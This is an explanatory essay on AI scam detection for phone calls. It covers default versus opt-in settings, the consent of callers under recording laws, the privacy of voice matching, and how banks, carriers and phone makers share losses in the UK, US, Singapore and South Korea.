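In August 2025, owners had to turn on Samsung's Korean detector in the Phone app's settings, according to Asia Economy. By June 2026 it was on by default. Han reports an adoption rate of about 84% in April 2026. If that is the share of eligible phones with the detector turned on, about one in six had it off, either because the owner refused it or because the owner never received the new default.

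Google's Scam Detection is off by default on Pixel phones. Samsung's similar feature is on by default on Galaxy phones with One UI 8.5 or later, according to the company's US support page, *How to use AI Scam detection on your Galaxy phone*. In the US, whether scam detection is on by default can therefore depend on which brand of phone a person buys.

Whether a scam detector is on by default can matter more than how well it detects scams. Suppose 1,000 scam calls reach phones that could run a detector. One that is on by default, runs on 84% of the phones and catches 60% of scams would warn about 504 of the calls. A perfect detector that only 20% of owners had turned on would warn about 200. People who find settings confusing would probably be less likely to turn it on, and they include many of the people who most need a warning.

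An advantage of opting in is that the owner has agreed to let software listen to their conversations. Samsung may ask for that agreement before each call. *Samsung prepares Scam Detection and deepfake alerts for calls on WhatsApp, Telegram* (Siddiqui and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes unreleased code in One UI 9.5 that would extend the company's scam detection to apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, let users choose which apps to include, and show a notification asking whether to check the call. This gives the owner a lot of control, but it asks for the decision at the worst time. The owner will tap "Start" if they already suspect the caller, but not if they trust a false prosecutor.

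Turning a feature on by default is easiest to justify when it is a warning that the phone produces by itself and the owner can dismiss. Telling relatives or delaying payments should require a clear yes from the owner, because a mistake affects the owner's reputation or money. Asking everyone to choose when they set up a new phone would be better still, as long as the question is simple and people who answer "not now" are asked again later.

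### The other person on the call

The owner's consent does not cover the caller. A caller who has never heard of Scam Detection may not know what its beep means. According to Samsung (2026), its screening assistant plays a greeting and then records what the caller says. The greeting at least makes clear that a machine has answered, so the caller can hang up before saying anything private.

US federal law allows a person to record their own call without telling the other side, but California requires the consent of everyone on a confidential call. South Korean law lets people record conversations they take part in and makes it a crime to record other people's. Lawmakers wrote these rules for recordings and wiretaps, and it is less clear how they apply to software that analyses speech and immediately discards it.

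One court ruling suggests that it matters what the software's maker can do with the call. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a federal judge in California refused in February 2025 to dismiss a lawsuit over a Google product that analyses calls to companies' customer service lines. The judge found that the allegation that Google could use the calls for its own purposes was enough at that stage. Under that reasoning, software that keeps everything on the phone should be easier to defend, but the ruling did not decide the question.

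To compare callers' voices with those of known scammers, the phone also has to measure the voices of innocent callers. Processing these voices on the phone and deleting the results limits the harm, but patients could still hang up on a nurse whose voice resembles a known criminal's.

Letting users choose how much of a call to share doesn't protect the privacy of the other person on the line. Wang and colleagues propose a setting, based on users' preferences, that determines how much of a call a phone sends to a server for analysis. At the most private level, the server might receive only counts of the names, places and phone numbers in each sentence. At a less private level, it would receive the sentences with the names removed. But each call involves two people, and the less cautious one would choose for both. A fairer rule would set a minimum level of privacy that the phone's owner could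 raise but not lower.

### Who pays for a mistake

When a detector misses a scam, the victim usually bears the loss first, and the law determines whether a bank has to repay it. UK rules that took effect in October 2024 require banks to reimburse most people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The rules don't cover cash handed to a courier.

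US law protects customers mainly against transfers they did not authorise. If a caller persuades a customer to send the money themselves, the bank generally doesn't have to repay it. An American bank therefore has less to lose than a British one when it ignores a warning sign.

Neither country's reimbursement rules make the phone maker or the carrier pay for a scam that its detector failed to flag. Since December 2024, Singapore has required phone companies to bear some phishing losses if they fail to filter scam texts properly and the bank has met its own duties, but the requirement doesn't cover payments that victims make on a caller's instructions.

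South Korean banks want phone carriers to share the cost of compensating victims, and the carriers have offered limited insurance. In July 2024, LG U+ began giving customers of at least two years free cover of up to 3 million won, for four months at a time. That October, SKT (2024) offered people who visited its shops a year of free cover, with a limit of 5 million won for those aged 65 and over. The higher limit was about an eighth of the average voice phishing loss that year.

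Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies contribute to a decision. SK Telecom's FAME system at Shinhan Card combines communication and financial data to block suspicious transactions, according to OECD's *SKT Launches AI Fraud Detection System 'FAME' with Shinhan Card* (2025). If it wrongly blocks a customer's payment for medicine, each company can blame the other. The customer needs one company that has to answer the complaint, and the card company is the obvious choice because it has the account.

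Whoever screens a person's calls rarely bears the consequences of blocking a wanted one. The FCC protects US phone companies from liability for blocking a wanted call by mistake if they use reasonable analytics and meet certain other conditions. Companies might block too few calls without this protection, but it also means that a patient who misses a call about a hospital bed has little prospect of compensation.

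UK law makes banks bear some of the cost of delaying payments they suspect are fraudulent. Since October 2024, banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, but they are liable for any interest or charges that the delay causes the customer. A bank that must also repay fraud victims has a reason to avoid both delaying legitimate payments and letting fraudulent ones through. Nobody has devised an equivalent for a phone that silences a grandson's call, partly because the harm from a missed call is so hard to value in money.
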